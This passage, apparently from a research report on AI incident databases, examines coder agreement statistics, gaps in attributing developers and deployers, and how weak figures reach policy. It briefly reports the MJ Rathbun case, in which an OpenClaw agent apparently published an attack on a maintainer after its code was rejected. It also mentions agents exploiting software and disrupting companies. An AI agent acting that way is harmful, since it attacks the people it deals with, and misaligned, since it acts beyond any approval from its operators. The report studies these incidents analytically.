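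The developer field has a similar problem. It lists OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and Moltbook, a social network for them. OpenClaw is a product, and in other incidents the AI Incident Database lists it under systems and names Peter Steinberger as a developer. Even the link to OpenClaw was at first partly inferred from the agent's profile. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, noted that the profile had a suspicious row of crustacean emoji, which fitted OpenClaw's lobster theme, and wrote that the agent did seem to be running on OpenClaw.

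The list of implicated systems also includes GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, and matplotlib, the project that rejected the code. The list doesn't show that matplotlib was the target. The database's later *MJ Rathbun* page replaces "Unknown large language model" with "Large language models" but still lists the agent as both deployer and system.

The Agent Incident Registry's categories would help here because they include "agent acted", which is the right role if nobody approved the post before publication. Kumar and colleagues treat an earlier bot as fully autonomous because it chose and published text without a human check, and MJ Rathbun might qualify for the same reason. But an operator can shape an agent's behaviour in advance. The entry lists SOUL.md, a file of instructions that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. If the operator had written instructions to attack critics,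 a human would be a major cause even without approving the post. An editor should therefore mark the role as debatable until the instructions are known.

However, a record without a field for the operator can make the software look like the only actor. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes agents exploiting software and disrupting companies, but names no developer, deployer or model. The description in the MJ Rathbun entry at least says that nobody had identified the operator. That may be out of date, because one of the entry's six reports is a post by Shambaugh titled "The Operator Came Forward".

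## Whether independent coders agree on the cause

A field for the developer or the main cause is useful only if different people would fill it in the same way. One coder might blame a chatbot for the false citations in the Australian Deloitte report, while another blames the staff who failed to check them. A count of causes would then depend partly on who did the coding. Researchers test this agreement, called inter-rater reliability, by having two or more coders work separately on the same incidents and measuring how often their codes match.

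### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents on which the coders chose the same code, but it can mislead when a code is rare. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had two people label 300 records of how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. The two coders agreed on 97% of the records for the label "Conflict of Interest Protections", but this was mostly because neither of them used it on 290 of the 300. One coder used it three times and the other eight, and both chose it for only one record.

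Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at random, but used each code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Coders would agree on the conflict-of-interest label 96.4% of the time by chance, so its kappa is only 0.17.

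Even kappa can hide disagreement when many of the codes are "unknown". Suppose two coders record which party mainly caused each of 100 incidents:

| | Coder B: developer | Coder B: deployer | Coder B: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: developer | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Coder A: deployer | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Coder A: unknown | 2 | 2 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

The coders agree on 10 + 10 + 56 = 76 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.76. Each coder uses "developer" for 20% of incidents, "deployer" for 20% and "unknown" for 60%, so Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.44. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.57. This counts as "moderate" agreement on a common scale devised by the statisticians Landis and Koch.

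Among the 36 incidents for which both coders named a party, they agree on who caused the harm in 20, or 56%. Each coder chose the developer half the time, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.11. The coders agree far more often on whether the reports support naming anyone. If "named" and "unknown" had been the only two options, they would have agreed on 92 incidents, with a kappa of 0.83.

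Almost half of AI incidents have no known developer, so a test of coder agreement on the developer field could get a good score mostly from the blanks. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table of coders' answers, or at least kappa both with and without the unknowns. Kappa without the unknowns also needs caution, because it leaves out the eight incidents for which only one coder named a party, and with just 36 incidents its margin of error is about ±0.3.

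Some codes have a natural order, such as a severity rating from 1 to 4. Weighted kappa treats a small disagreement on such a scale as less serious than a large one. The quadratic version penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as heavily as a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa would suit a confidence label with several levels, but not a choice between developer, deployer and unknown, because those categories have no order.

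Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing codes. In the example, alpha is also 0.57. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

### The MIT pilot

In June 2026 MIT published a small test of the language-model coding behind its AI Incident Tracker. It chose ten incidents, one from each of its seven domains of risk and an extra one from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded every incident separately, then discussed their differences until they had one agreed answer for each code. Eight models coded the same reports under the same five schemes:

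| Scheme | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models, with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm, ten ratings per incident | Weighted kappa of 0.31 | Several reached or passed the human level |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Weighted kappa of 0.56 | Four of the eight did worse than chance |
| Causal categories, three codes per incident | Measured by exact matches only | All eight comfortably passed the human level |
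| Risk domain, seven options | Measured by exact matches only | Most were near the human level and one clearly above it |
| Risk subdomain, 24 options | Measured by exact matches only | Some fell short by about one incident |

Agreement between the human reviewers was low enough to be a concern in itself. Their kappa of 0.31 is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, although both had read the same reports and followed the same instructions. MIT suggests that the reviewers' different levels of experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgement all contributed.

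The models' results look much better on the three causal codes, which record whether AI or a human was the main cause, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Either these codes are easy to assign, or the reviewers agreed with each other so little that the models could easily beat them.

The codes may be easy to assign, since MIT found the causal scheme the least difficult of the five for the models. Exact matches also include chance matches, which are common when one answer dominates. In the AI Incident Database, MIT's classifier gives AI as the main cause of 71% of incidents and a human as the main cause of 28%. Two coders assigning labels at random at those rates would match 58% of the time. The timing code is probably even easier, since people seldom report harm from a system that is not yet in use.

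But the comparison also favoured the models. MIT compared the reviewers with each other before they had discussed their answers, but compared the models with the answers the reviewers agreed on afterwards. Suppose the reviewers first agreed on 70% of the causal codes, then settled each dispute by adopting one of their two answers. On average, each reviewer's original codes would match 85% of the final ones. A model that matched 80% would beat the human benchmark of 70%, but would match fewer of the final codes than the average reviewer. (The 85% gives the reviewers a slight advantage, because they helped decide the final answers.) The causal result therefore probably reflects both easy codes and a low human benchmark.

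The models did worst on the EU risk level, where the reviewers had agreed fairly well. To improve the instructions, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached or passed the human level on every scheme. However, the researchers tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents they had used to develop them, so the improvement may not carry over to others. With only ten incidents, one changed answer also moves a percentage by ten points. MIT plans a larger study that keeps some incidents back for checking.

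None of the five schemes covers who developed or deployed the system, so the pilot provides no evidence about these two fields, which matter most when the model is unknown.

### Agreement on the developer and deployer

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on the provider and deployer roles, using two language models instead of two people. They combined 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the provider and deployer in each incident and gave a supporting quotation and an explanation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a fixed 10% of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers and between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers.

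Deployers were probably harder to identify because coders had to decide who was using the system and in what capacity, while a news story that names a product usually makes its provider, or developer, easy to find. For example, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and a group of hackers as deployers in a case where the hackers exploited Meta's AI system. Allmendinger and colleagues told their models to ignore the database's labels and apply the AI Act's definition, which excludes people who use AI privately.

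The wide range for deployers, from 0.66 to 0.84, is also a concern. The sample stayed the same, so at least one model changed some of its answers between runs. A researcher who ran the coding once could have reported either figure.

Both models come from Anthropic, so they may well misread a story in the same way. A human check on 100 incidents partly addresses this. Opus 5.5 and a human coder had a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels, but that figure also covers the type of risk and the kind of victim, so agreement on deployers could be weaker. A test with two human editors would be more relevant to the AI Incident Database, whose editors fill in the role fields by hand.

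### Events are easier to code than interpretations

The study of incident responses by Popchanovska and colleagues shows how much agreement depends on the question. Their two coders and a language model, GPT-5-mini, applied the same 32 labels under the same instructions. Overall, the two people had a kappa of 0.76. These are four of the individual labels:

| Label | Two people, raw agreement | Two people, kappa | Model and first coder, kappa | Model and second coder, kappa |
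|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and law enforcement action | 97% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Incident investigation | 97% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Denial and defensive action | 93% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 97% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Reporters usually state plainly that a lawsuit or an arrest happened, but coding a denial takes more interpretation. The label applies when a company publicly rejects responsibility, but not when it disputes technical details while fixing the problem. A coder must decide which of these a carefully worded statement describes. Naming the main cause of an incident is much more like coding a denial than coding a lawsuit, so agreement on it is likely to be nearer the lower figure.

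Coders could give a record up to five labels. Popchanovska and colleagues compared the two coders' sets of labels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. The coders shared 931 labels out of 1,417, an index of 0.66, and chose identical sets for only 81 of the 300 records. According to the published totals, one coder assigned about 1,080 labels and the other about 1,270, so part of the disagreement was evidently about how much evidence a label needs. Coders who can list several contributing factors will probably differ in the same way.

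*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, provides the closest test of whether coders agree on causes. Two coders independently assigned each incident a category of harm and one "primary failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. On a random sample of 150 incidents, they agreed slightly less on the failure mode (alpha = 0.67) than on the harm (alpha = 0.73).

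Coders who understand an incident equally well may still disagree because the field for the primary failure mode allows only one answer. In one example, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded an ordinary reliability failure as the primary mode and mentioned the lack of a human check before the armed response as a contributing failure. Another coder could reasonably reverse the two.

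Coders agreed least on whether an incident broke the norms of its setting or broke governance rules, and on whether a use was improper or malicious. Because none of these is a defect in the model, confusing them does little to weaken the study's broad finding that harm to children occurs more often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse than alongside model defects. It does weaken any ranking of those three against one another. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

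### Better evidence and clearer rules

The Microsoft engineers who sorted serious failures of an AI cloud service by root cause agreed much better. For 31 incidents that they labelled a second time, Ranganathan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). That implies about two disagreements, if the 31 had the same mix of causes as the full set. The reported raw agreement of "about 90%" would instead mean about three disagreements and a kappa nearer 0.83.

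The engineers had server logs, error rates and detailed internal reviews, while a coder of public incidents often has a few news articles. Agreement was also easier for the engineers because they worked on the same service and chose between only four causes. Before the main coding, two of them tried out a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, and the team rewrote the rules wherever they disagreed. Their rule of picking the first cause in the summary also made them agree more often, even though the first cause listed is not necessarily the most important.

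Clearer rules don't settle every disagreement between coders when the evidence is thin. The CSET coders, who recorded whether a technology was clearly linked to a harm, repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between coders but didn't remove it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience. They give no kappa, so readers can't compare how well coders agreed on CSET's "yes", "no" and "maybe" with agreement under the other schemes.

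In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted AI failures into six classes and asked one other engineer to classify 20 of them. They agreed on all 20, giving a kappa of 1.00, but the sample is too small to show that coders would almost always agree. Two coders who agreed on only 86% of such incidents in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching on all 20. The engineer also worked from short descriptions of the incidents, which leave fewer details to disagree about than several articles would.

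Two of the 20 incidents involved invented legal advice or citations, much like the false references in the Deloitte report. The mechanism belonged in the class for model failures, but the result belonged in the class for safety and compliance. Both coders chose safety and compliance, so in those cases they agreed on the consequence and not on the cause.

Aviation's human-factors scheme, HFACS, has had mixed results in published tests, and its finer categories are a common source of disagreement. Two coders might disagree about whether Uber's cut to one operator per car was bad planning or a decision about resources, but they would still agree that the failing occurred above the operator's level. Merging categories can never lower percentage agreement, but it removes detail that a company might need to fix the problem.

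Routine medical-device reports can't show whether coders agree on the cause, because only the manufacturer codes it. Researchers could easily test agreement by hiding the manufacturer's conclusion code and asking a second coder to choose one from the written account.

### Language models as coders

Language models now do much of this work because no team of volunteers could code thousands of incidents by hand. In the study of incident responses, the model's overall kappa was 0.84 with one person and 0.88 with the other, while the kappa between the two people was 0.76. This test is fairer than the one in the MIT pilot because the model's labels were compared with each person's original labels. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a written scheme about as consistently as people do.

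A model may also code the same incident differently from one run to the next. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Consistency is only a minimum requirement for a coder, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 100%.

Researchers usually improve a model's agreement with human coders by rewriting its instructions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to decide which incidents had happened at work. Two researchers coded the same 100 incidents and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. The model's first attempt had a kappa of 0.66 with the researchers' agreed answers. After the researchers added rules to prevent the mistakes it had made, its kappa rose to 0.85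 on those incidents. Some of that gain may come from rules that happen to suit them, so a fairer test would use 100 new incidents.

The 0.85 also applies only to an easy question. The study then asked the model a but-for question, whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had had the opposite trait, such as being practical instead of imaginative. From the answers, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues concluded that a mismatch between the AI's traits and what workers wanted had caused 83% of workplace incidents. They attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers because 197 developers in a survey, who had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, had preferred the trait that caused the problem. High agreement on whether a lawyer was at work does not support either causal figure.

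### Why agreement is not accuracy

Coders who rely on the same mistaken article will agree on the wrong cause. The day after the Tempe crash, news coverage centred on the police chief's suggestion that the victim might be to blame. Ten careful coders working from those stories might all have recorded her as the main cause, with a kappa close to 1. Official investigators later identified a different probable cause. In the Deloitte case, coders who relied on the OECD's summary would all have blamed GPT-4o without good evidence.

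Errors can also arise before the coders see the material. Popchanovska and colleagues first had a model extract a list of actions from each article, and their human coders saw only the list. Another model checked 375 extracted statements and judged 86.7% faithful to the source. Most of the others omitted a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim. If "the company allegedly ignored warnings" becomes "the company ignored warnings", both coders will treat the accusation as a fact, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

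Mylius used a similar two-step design in the tool that preceded the MIT tracker. The model first summarised the incident and listed the harms. In a separate request, it rated their severity without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to misclassifications. This keeps reporters' opinions out of the second step, but errors from the first step can carry over into it.

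Training can also lead coders to agree on a wrong answer. Coders who learned from the bone-plate example in the medical-device guide would consistently record an unknown cause as a known one.

Coders can also disagree without either being wrong. If one coder names the chatbot in the Deloitte case and another names the reviewers, each has identified a real cause. If an editor made them agree on one, the record would be tidier but less accurate.

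### A study that would test both

Researchers could measure agreement and accuracy together by using incidents whose causes came to light later. They might find about 60, such as the Tempe crash, the Australian Deloitte case, and failures that a court or the company has since explained in detail. For each incident, they would collect only the news articles from the first two weeks. They should also include a few incidents that investigators examined but couldn't explain, so that coders who always name a cause would sometimes be wrong.

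The study could then run as follows:

1. Several people who don't know how the cases ended code each incident separately. Models from different companies do the same, provided their training data ended before the cause became public.
2. Each coder names the developer and the deployer, or marks them as not stated. They list as many contributing factors as they think the evidence supports, with a confidence label for each.
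3. Half of the coders, chosen at random, also receive the later evidence, such as logs or a company's letter, but not anyone's conclusion about the cause.
4. The researchers calculate alpha for each field, with and without the "not stated" codes.
5. They compare the codes based on news alone with the cause that was eventually established.

The Microsoft study leaves open why coders disagree, and the third step would settle it. If the coders with logs and letters agree much better than the others, thin evidence is the main problem. If they agree no better, the categories need to be revised.

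In the fifth step, a coder who names either an official cause or an official contributing factor should get credit, because the distinction between them is partly a choice of emphasis. The researchers should count "not stated" answers separately, because they are honest but uninformative. They could also check how often the causes marked "known" and "potential" proved correct.

Sixty incidents would be enough to estimate accuracy to within about 12 percentage points. To estimate coders' agreement on the choice between developer and deployer to within 0.1, at a kappa of around 0.5, the researchers would need about 290 incidents for which both coders named a party. If both coders named a party as often as in the 100-incident example, reaching that number would mean coding about 800 incidents. These could be ordinary incidents, since measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answer.

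The 60 incidents with known causes wouldn't be typical, because investigators and journalists look hardest at deaths, scandals and large companies. Early news coverage of those cases may also be better than usual, or just more plentiful. Regulators may eventually hold a more varied set of cases. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice committed developers of the most powerful models to include a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident. Researchers could check how often the public records had the cause right if the European AI Office gave them access to some of those analyses.

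## Whether vague attributions mislead policy debates

Coders can't enter a name that no source gives, so any count of incidents by company leaves out a large share of the cases. For this to mislead governments, the missing names must bias the statistics, the biased statistics must get into policy documents, and they must then change decisions. There is good evidence that missing names make rankings of companies unreliable. In a few documented cases, weak statistics about AI have reached official publications. There is almost no evidence that such a statistic changed a decision.

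### How many incidents lack a developer

Richards and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They used a copy of the AI Incident Database from 10 March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by whether anyone had identified the developer and the deployer, and treated labels such as "unknown hacker" as unknown.

| Developer and deployer | Share of incidents |
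|---|---|
| Both known, and the same | Almost 45% |
| Both known, but different | About 27% |
| Only one known | About 19% |
| Neither known | 9.4% |

(The two middle rows follow from the reported finding that both parties were known in 71.5% of incidents.) The developer was therefore unknown in between 9.4% and 28.5% of incidents. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* page, which uses the same database, gives the share as "almost a half".

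The dates of the incidents explain part of the gap. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents (426), but 57% of those from 2025. Scammers seldom reveal which tools they used.

But if the database held 1,217 incidents, those added after March 2025 can't explain the whole gap. The March 2025 copy had at most about 274 incidents without a known developer, based on the upper limit of 28.5%. That number would have had to rise by about 310 to reach 48% of 1,217, but the database grew by only about 255 incidents. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. At that size, about 77% of the incidents added since March 2025 would have to lack a known developer for the overall share to reach 48%, which is high but possible.

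Definitions probably matter too. If an incident involves a named chatbot and an unidentified voice-cloning tool, one researcher could count the developer as known and another could count it as unknown. Class labels such as "Deepfake technology developers" raise the same problem, because a program that searches for the word "unknown" would treat this label as a name, though it doesn't identify anyone. Richards and colleagues mention only limited cleaning of the labels, and MIT doesn't give its rule.

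MIT may also have calculated "almost a half" from only some of the incidents in the database. It gives OpenAI 14% and Meta 10% of the incidents in which the developer was one of the ten most frequently reported. If all ten were companies, their shares would add up to at least 100%, so the eight behind Meta would average at least 9.5% each. They are unlikely to be that close to Meta, so "unknown" was more likely one of the ten. If "almost a half" is also a share of these incidents, the share of all incidents would be lower. For example, if the ten covered 60% of the database, 48% of that would be about 29% of all incidents, close to the upper limit from Richards and colleagues.

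### Why a ranking of companies is unsettled

In a hypothetical database of 1,000 incidents, each incident has a single developer and every name recorded is correct. The records name company A in 140 incidents, company B in 100, other companies in 280, and nobody in the remaining 480.

| | Named incidents | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 140 | 14% | 62% |
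| Company B | 100 | 10% | 58% |

A's share is 14% if it built none of the 480 unidentified systems and (140 + 480) / 1,000, or 62%, if it built all of them. B's range, calculated the same way, overlaps almost entirely with A's, so we can't tell from the records which company had more incidents. B would overtake A if it had built 41 more of the unidentified systems than A did. If A had built none, B would need less than 9% of the 480.

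A researcher might drop the unnamed cases and report that A developed the system in 27% of incidents with a known developer (140 out of 520). This is a good estimate for the whole database only if A's products are as common among the unnamed cases as among the named ones. There is reason to doubt that, since Richards and colleagues found that 80% of the incidents with neither party known involved deepfakes. Those incidents would include few from a company that makes only chatbots but might include many from the maker of a face-swapping app.

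Editors can narrow the ranges if they know what type of technology was involved. If 300 of the 480 unnamed cases involve fake videos, and A has never made a video generator, A's highest possible share falls from 62% to 32%. A class label such as "Synthetic video generation technology" is therefore useful to a statistician even when it adds little to the individual record.

Incident reports are more likely to name famous brands. Suppose companies A and B each built the systems involved in 200 incidents. Victims and reporters recognise A's better-known product 70% of the time and B's product 50% of the time. The database will then list 140 incidents for A and 100 for B, so A will appear to have 40% more incidents even though the true numbers are equal.

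Even if every incident record named the product involved, the counts wouldn't show which product was safer. Suppose product A has 140 incidents and a billion users, while product B has 100 incidents and 100 million users. B has fewer incidents, but its rate is one per million users, about seven times A's rate of 0.14. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. That measure could be miles driven for cars or pictures made for an image generator, though outsiders seldom know how many pictures a generator has made.

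Small labeling choices can change which company ranks first. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the most frequent deployers among the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Tesla had 39, Facebook 36, Google 28 and "unknown" 23. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 but kept the old name for its social network. If editors had filed four other incidents under "Meta" and later combined the two labels, Meta would have passed Tesla without any new incident. It isn't clear that editors should combine the labels, because Atherton and McGregor accept former names as aliases but forbid merging a company with its product.

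The interests of a few volunteers can have a similar effect. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people submitted about half of the incidents. If one of them had taken a special interest in Google, the order might have been different. Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police use of AI such as ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound.

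All this shows that a ranking could easily be wrong, but it does not show that any published ranking is wrong. To measure the bias, someone would have to identify the systems in a sample of cases where they were unnamed and compare them with the systems in cases where they were named.

### Deepfakes and the demand for new laws

In an analysis by Richards and colleagues, incidents with no known developer or deployer produced the strongest demands for a response and for legislation, although one might expect policymakers to neglect incidents when nobody knows whom to hold responsible.

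The numerical evidence comes from a label that the database's editors introduced in 2023 to mark responses to an incident. They had applied it to 163 reports on 48 incidents. These included roughly 15% of all incidents with no known developer or deployer (about 14 incidents), and 4% of the much larger group in which a single known party was both developer and deployer (about 16 incidents).

The editors meant the label for official statements by the companies involved, but only five of the 163 reports fitted that description. Most of the rest recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or a company's remarks to a journalist. The percentages therefore reflect public reaction more than companies' admissions of responsibility. They may also reflect timing, since deepfake cases became common around when the editors began using the label.

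The main example is the fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, a case with 21 of the labelled responses. Police had not recovered any of the images. A 14-year-old student and her mother campaigned for a change in the law and met lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images. Two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill that would criminalize sharing such images without consent and require AI tools to disclose that their output is artificial.

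This case is the best-documented path from an AI incident to legislative action. A family, reporters and politicians spread the story without relying on statistics or a database. The federal bill's sponsors were reintroducing it, so some version already existed, and the case probably added urgency.

The comparison also doesn't show that the missing names caused the demand for laws. Sexual images of schoolgirls would have caused outrage even if everyone had known which app made them. A fairer test would compare deepfake cases in which the app was known with similar ones in which it wasn't.

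Richards and colleagues suggest that anonymity may have distorted the debate in one way. Legislators concentrated almost entirely on punishing the person who made or shared the images, and paid little attention to the social media companies whose services make it easy to share them without revealing their source. If so, missing information affected whom the law addressed. But lawmakers also had reason to start with the perpetrators, who were plainly at fault, and the federal bill's disclosure rule would apply to AI tools whether or not anyone could name the one used in Westfield.

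### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Criminals use ransomware to lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

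This number comes from labelling criminal groups as AI-enabled and counting all their attacks, without examining how each attack worked. The eight groups in the table account for all 2,272 attacks, including 815 by LockBit. If Deloitte had used a chatbot for one set of footnotes, the same method could classify every Deloitte report of the past two years as AI-driven.

The labels had weak support. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but the advisories do not mention AI, as Socket's *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* pointed out. These four groups carried out 1,707 of the attacks attributed to AI. Without them, that total falls to 565, or 20% of all attacks, and even for those the paper shows at most that the group responsible had used AI at some point.

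The wording also grew stronger as people repeated the number, and a loose description of eight gangs became a claim about how more than two thousand attacks were carried out. A table in the paper refers to events "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors", while the subtitle is "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". In September 2025, the trade journalist Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that criminals were deploying AI agents that could run a whole campaign by themselves.

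Security researchers objected to the paper. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argued that firms that investigate break-ins keep finding the same familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. Socket noted a commercial interest, since two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for assessing cyber risk.

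The paper is good evidence that a vague attribution can produce a badly misleading statistic, and that journalists will repeat it. However, no congressional hearing or UK parliamentary document is known to have used the 80% figure. Someone may have mentioned it in a private briefing, but there is no public sign that it influenced a law, budget or regulation.

American lawmakers also connected AI with ransomware independently of the paper. The Hill's *AI making ransomware easier, more prevalent, committee hears* describes a House committee hearing that probably took place before the paper appeared, since its figures were for 2023. Representative Young Kim warned that criminals would use AI to exploit their victims' weaknesses. The article's main statistic, more than $1 billion in ransoms from American organisations, covered ransomware in general and didn't measure AI's role in it.

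### A phishing figure that grew

A similar number did appear in an official publication, the annual threat survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* states that "reportedly over 80% of all phishing emails" identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money.

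The figure is vague because "to some extent" could cover anything from an email that a chatbot wrote to one that a criminal wrote and then spell-checked with a chatbot. It also comes without a model name or an explanation of how anyone detected the AI.

ENISA broadened the claim in its advice to the public for an October awareness campaign, saying that AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". Social engineering is any attempt to manipulate people into compromising their security, including by phone or with fake web pages. If phishing emails made up half of this activity and AI had no part in the rest, AI use in 80% of the emails would account for only 40% of the total. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across Europe* then repeated the broader claim without "reportedly", presenting a second-hand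 estimate as fact.

This case supports the claim that weak statistics enter policy documents, but careless handling of an uncertain number was at least as much to blame as the failure to name the model. Even if ENISA had known which chatbot criminals preferred, it could still have confused phishing emails with all social engineering.

The effect on decisions is harder to find. ENISA used the figure to urge people to watch out for phishing, which would have been sensible advice even if the true share had been 10%. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, expected AI to make large-scale social engineering much easier, but the top recommendation in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* was still to patch internet-facing systems promptly. The report also recommended phishing-resistant login methods, which work equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email.

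### Incident counts as an argument for reporting rules

Policy papers about AI incidents mostly cite the growing number of incidents rather than the names of companies. Dixon and Frase opened their 2024 proposal for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting by observing that incidents had become more frequent. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson charts data from the AI Incident Database under the heading "Related incidents are growing rapidly".

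Changes in reporting can distort the total number of incidents, even though missing names can't. The AI Incident Database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 962 ten months later. AI may have caused more harm in that time, journalists may have written more about it, or volunteers may have submitted more of what they read. Thompson's slide includes a warning that most incidents go unreported.

This flaw barely weakens the argument for reporting rules. If nobody can tell whether incidents are really increasing, that is a reason to collect better data. The same chart would be much weaker evidence that AI systems have become more dangerous.

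There is also no known evidence that incident counts have influenced a policy decision. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and prepare for federal incident reporting. McGregor (2026) welcomed the bill in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* but did not suggest that incident counts had prompted it. No bill is known to cite such counts.

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says its team helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, and that European and international standards bodies then began work on their own standards. If that is right, the database has affected policy mainly through its definition of an incident, and not through any ranking of developers.

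### Duties that don't depend on a name

Vague attributions don't always mislead policy debates, because governments often don't need to know which model was involved. Of the 426 incidents that MIT attributes to malicious actors, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. According to the MIT Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. These figures show that people are using fake media to cheat others, even if nobody has identified any of the tools.

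Missing information also affects this kind of statistic less, because reports nearly always describe the harm, even when they don't name the product. If 350 of 1,000 incidents clearly involve malicious use and another 50 are unclear, the true share in the database is between 35% and 40%. Company A's share in the earlier example could be anywhere from 14% to 62%.

Many possible rules rest on patterns like these. A government could require banks to delay unusual transfers, all image generators to mark their output, or social platforms to remove fake nudes quickly. It could also require consultancies to check and disclose their use of AI in reports for public clients. None of these rules would have to name OpenAI or any other company, and none would need changing if the most popular chatbot lost its lead.

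The patterns in the incident records may not be real, and naming the models wouldn't fix that. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its sample is inevitably somewhat biased because reporting is voluntary. The sample favours harms that somebody notices and tells a journalist about. According to the MIT Risk Repository, few of the recent incidents involving malicious actors are cyberattacks. This is some evidence against the claim that AI drives most ransomware, but it doesn't refute the claim, because companies often keep attacks quiet and news stories seldom explain how the attackers got in. The higher count of fraud in the database would therefore be a weak basis for a rule that directs money to fighting fraud instead of cyberattacks.

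A regulator needs the name of a product or company, not just a label such as "Image generation technology", to order a recall, impose a fine or exclude a supplier from public contracts. Rules that cover every company can also be wasteful. Suppose one careless app produced 90 of every 100 fake nudes that reached the police. Action against that app would prevent most of the harm, while a duty on every image generator would burden hundreds of companies that had done nothing wrong. Records without names can't show whether the harm comes mostly from one app or from many.

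McGregor argues that governments find it hard to collect data that might increase the liability of powerful firms, and therefore advises them to begin with AI security incidents, for which they already have ways of sharing information. This might get a reporting system started sooner, but it would leave out most of the fraud cases in the public databases and ordinary failures such as Deloitte's false citations.
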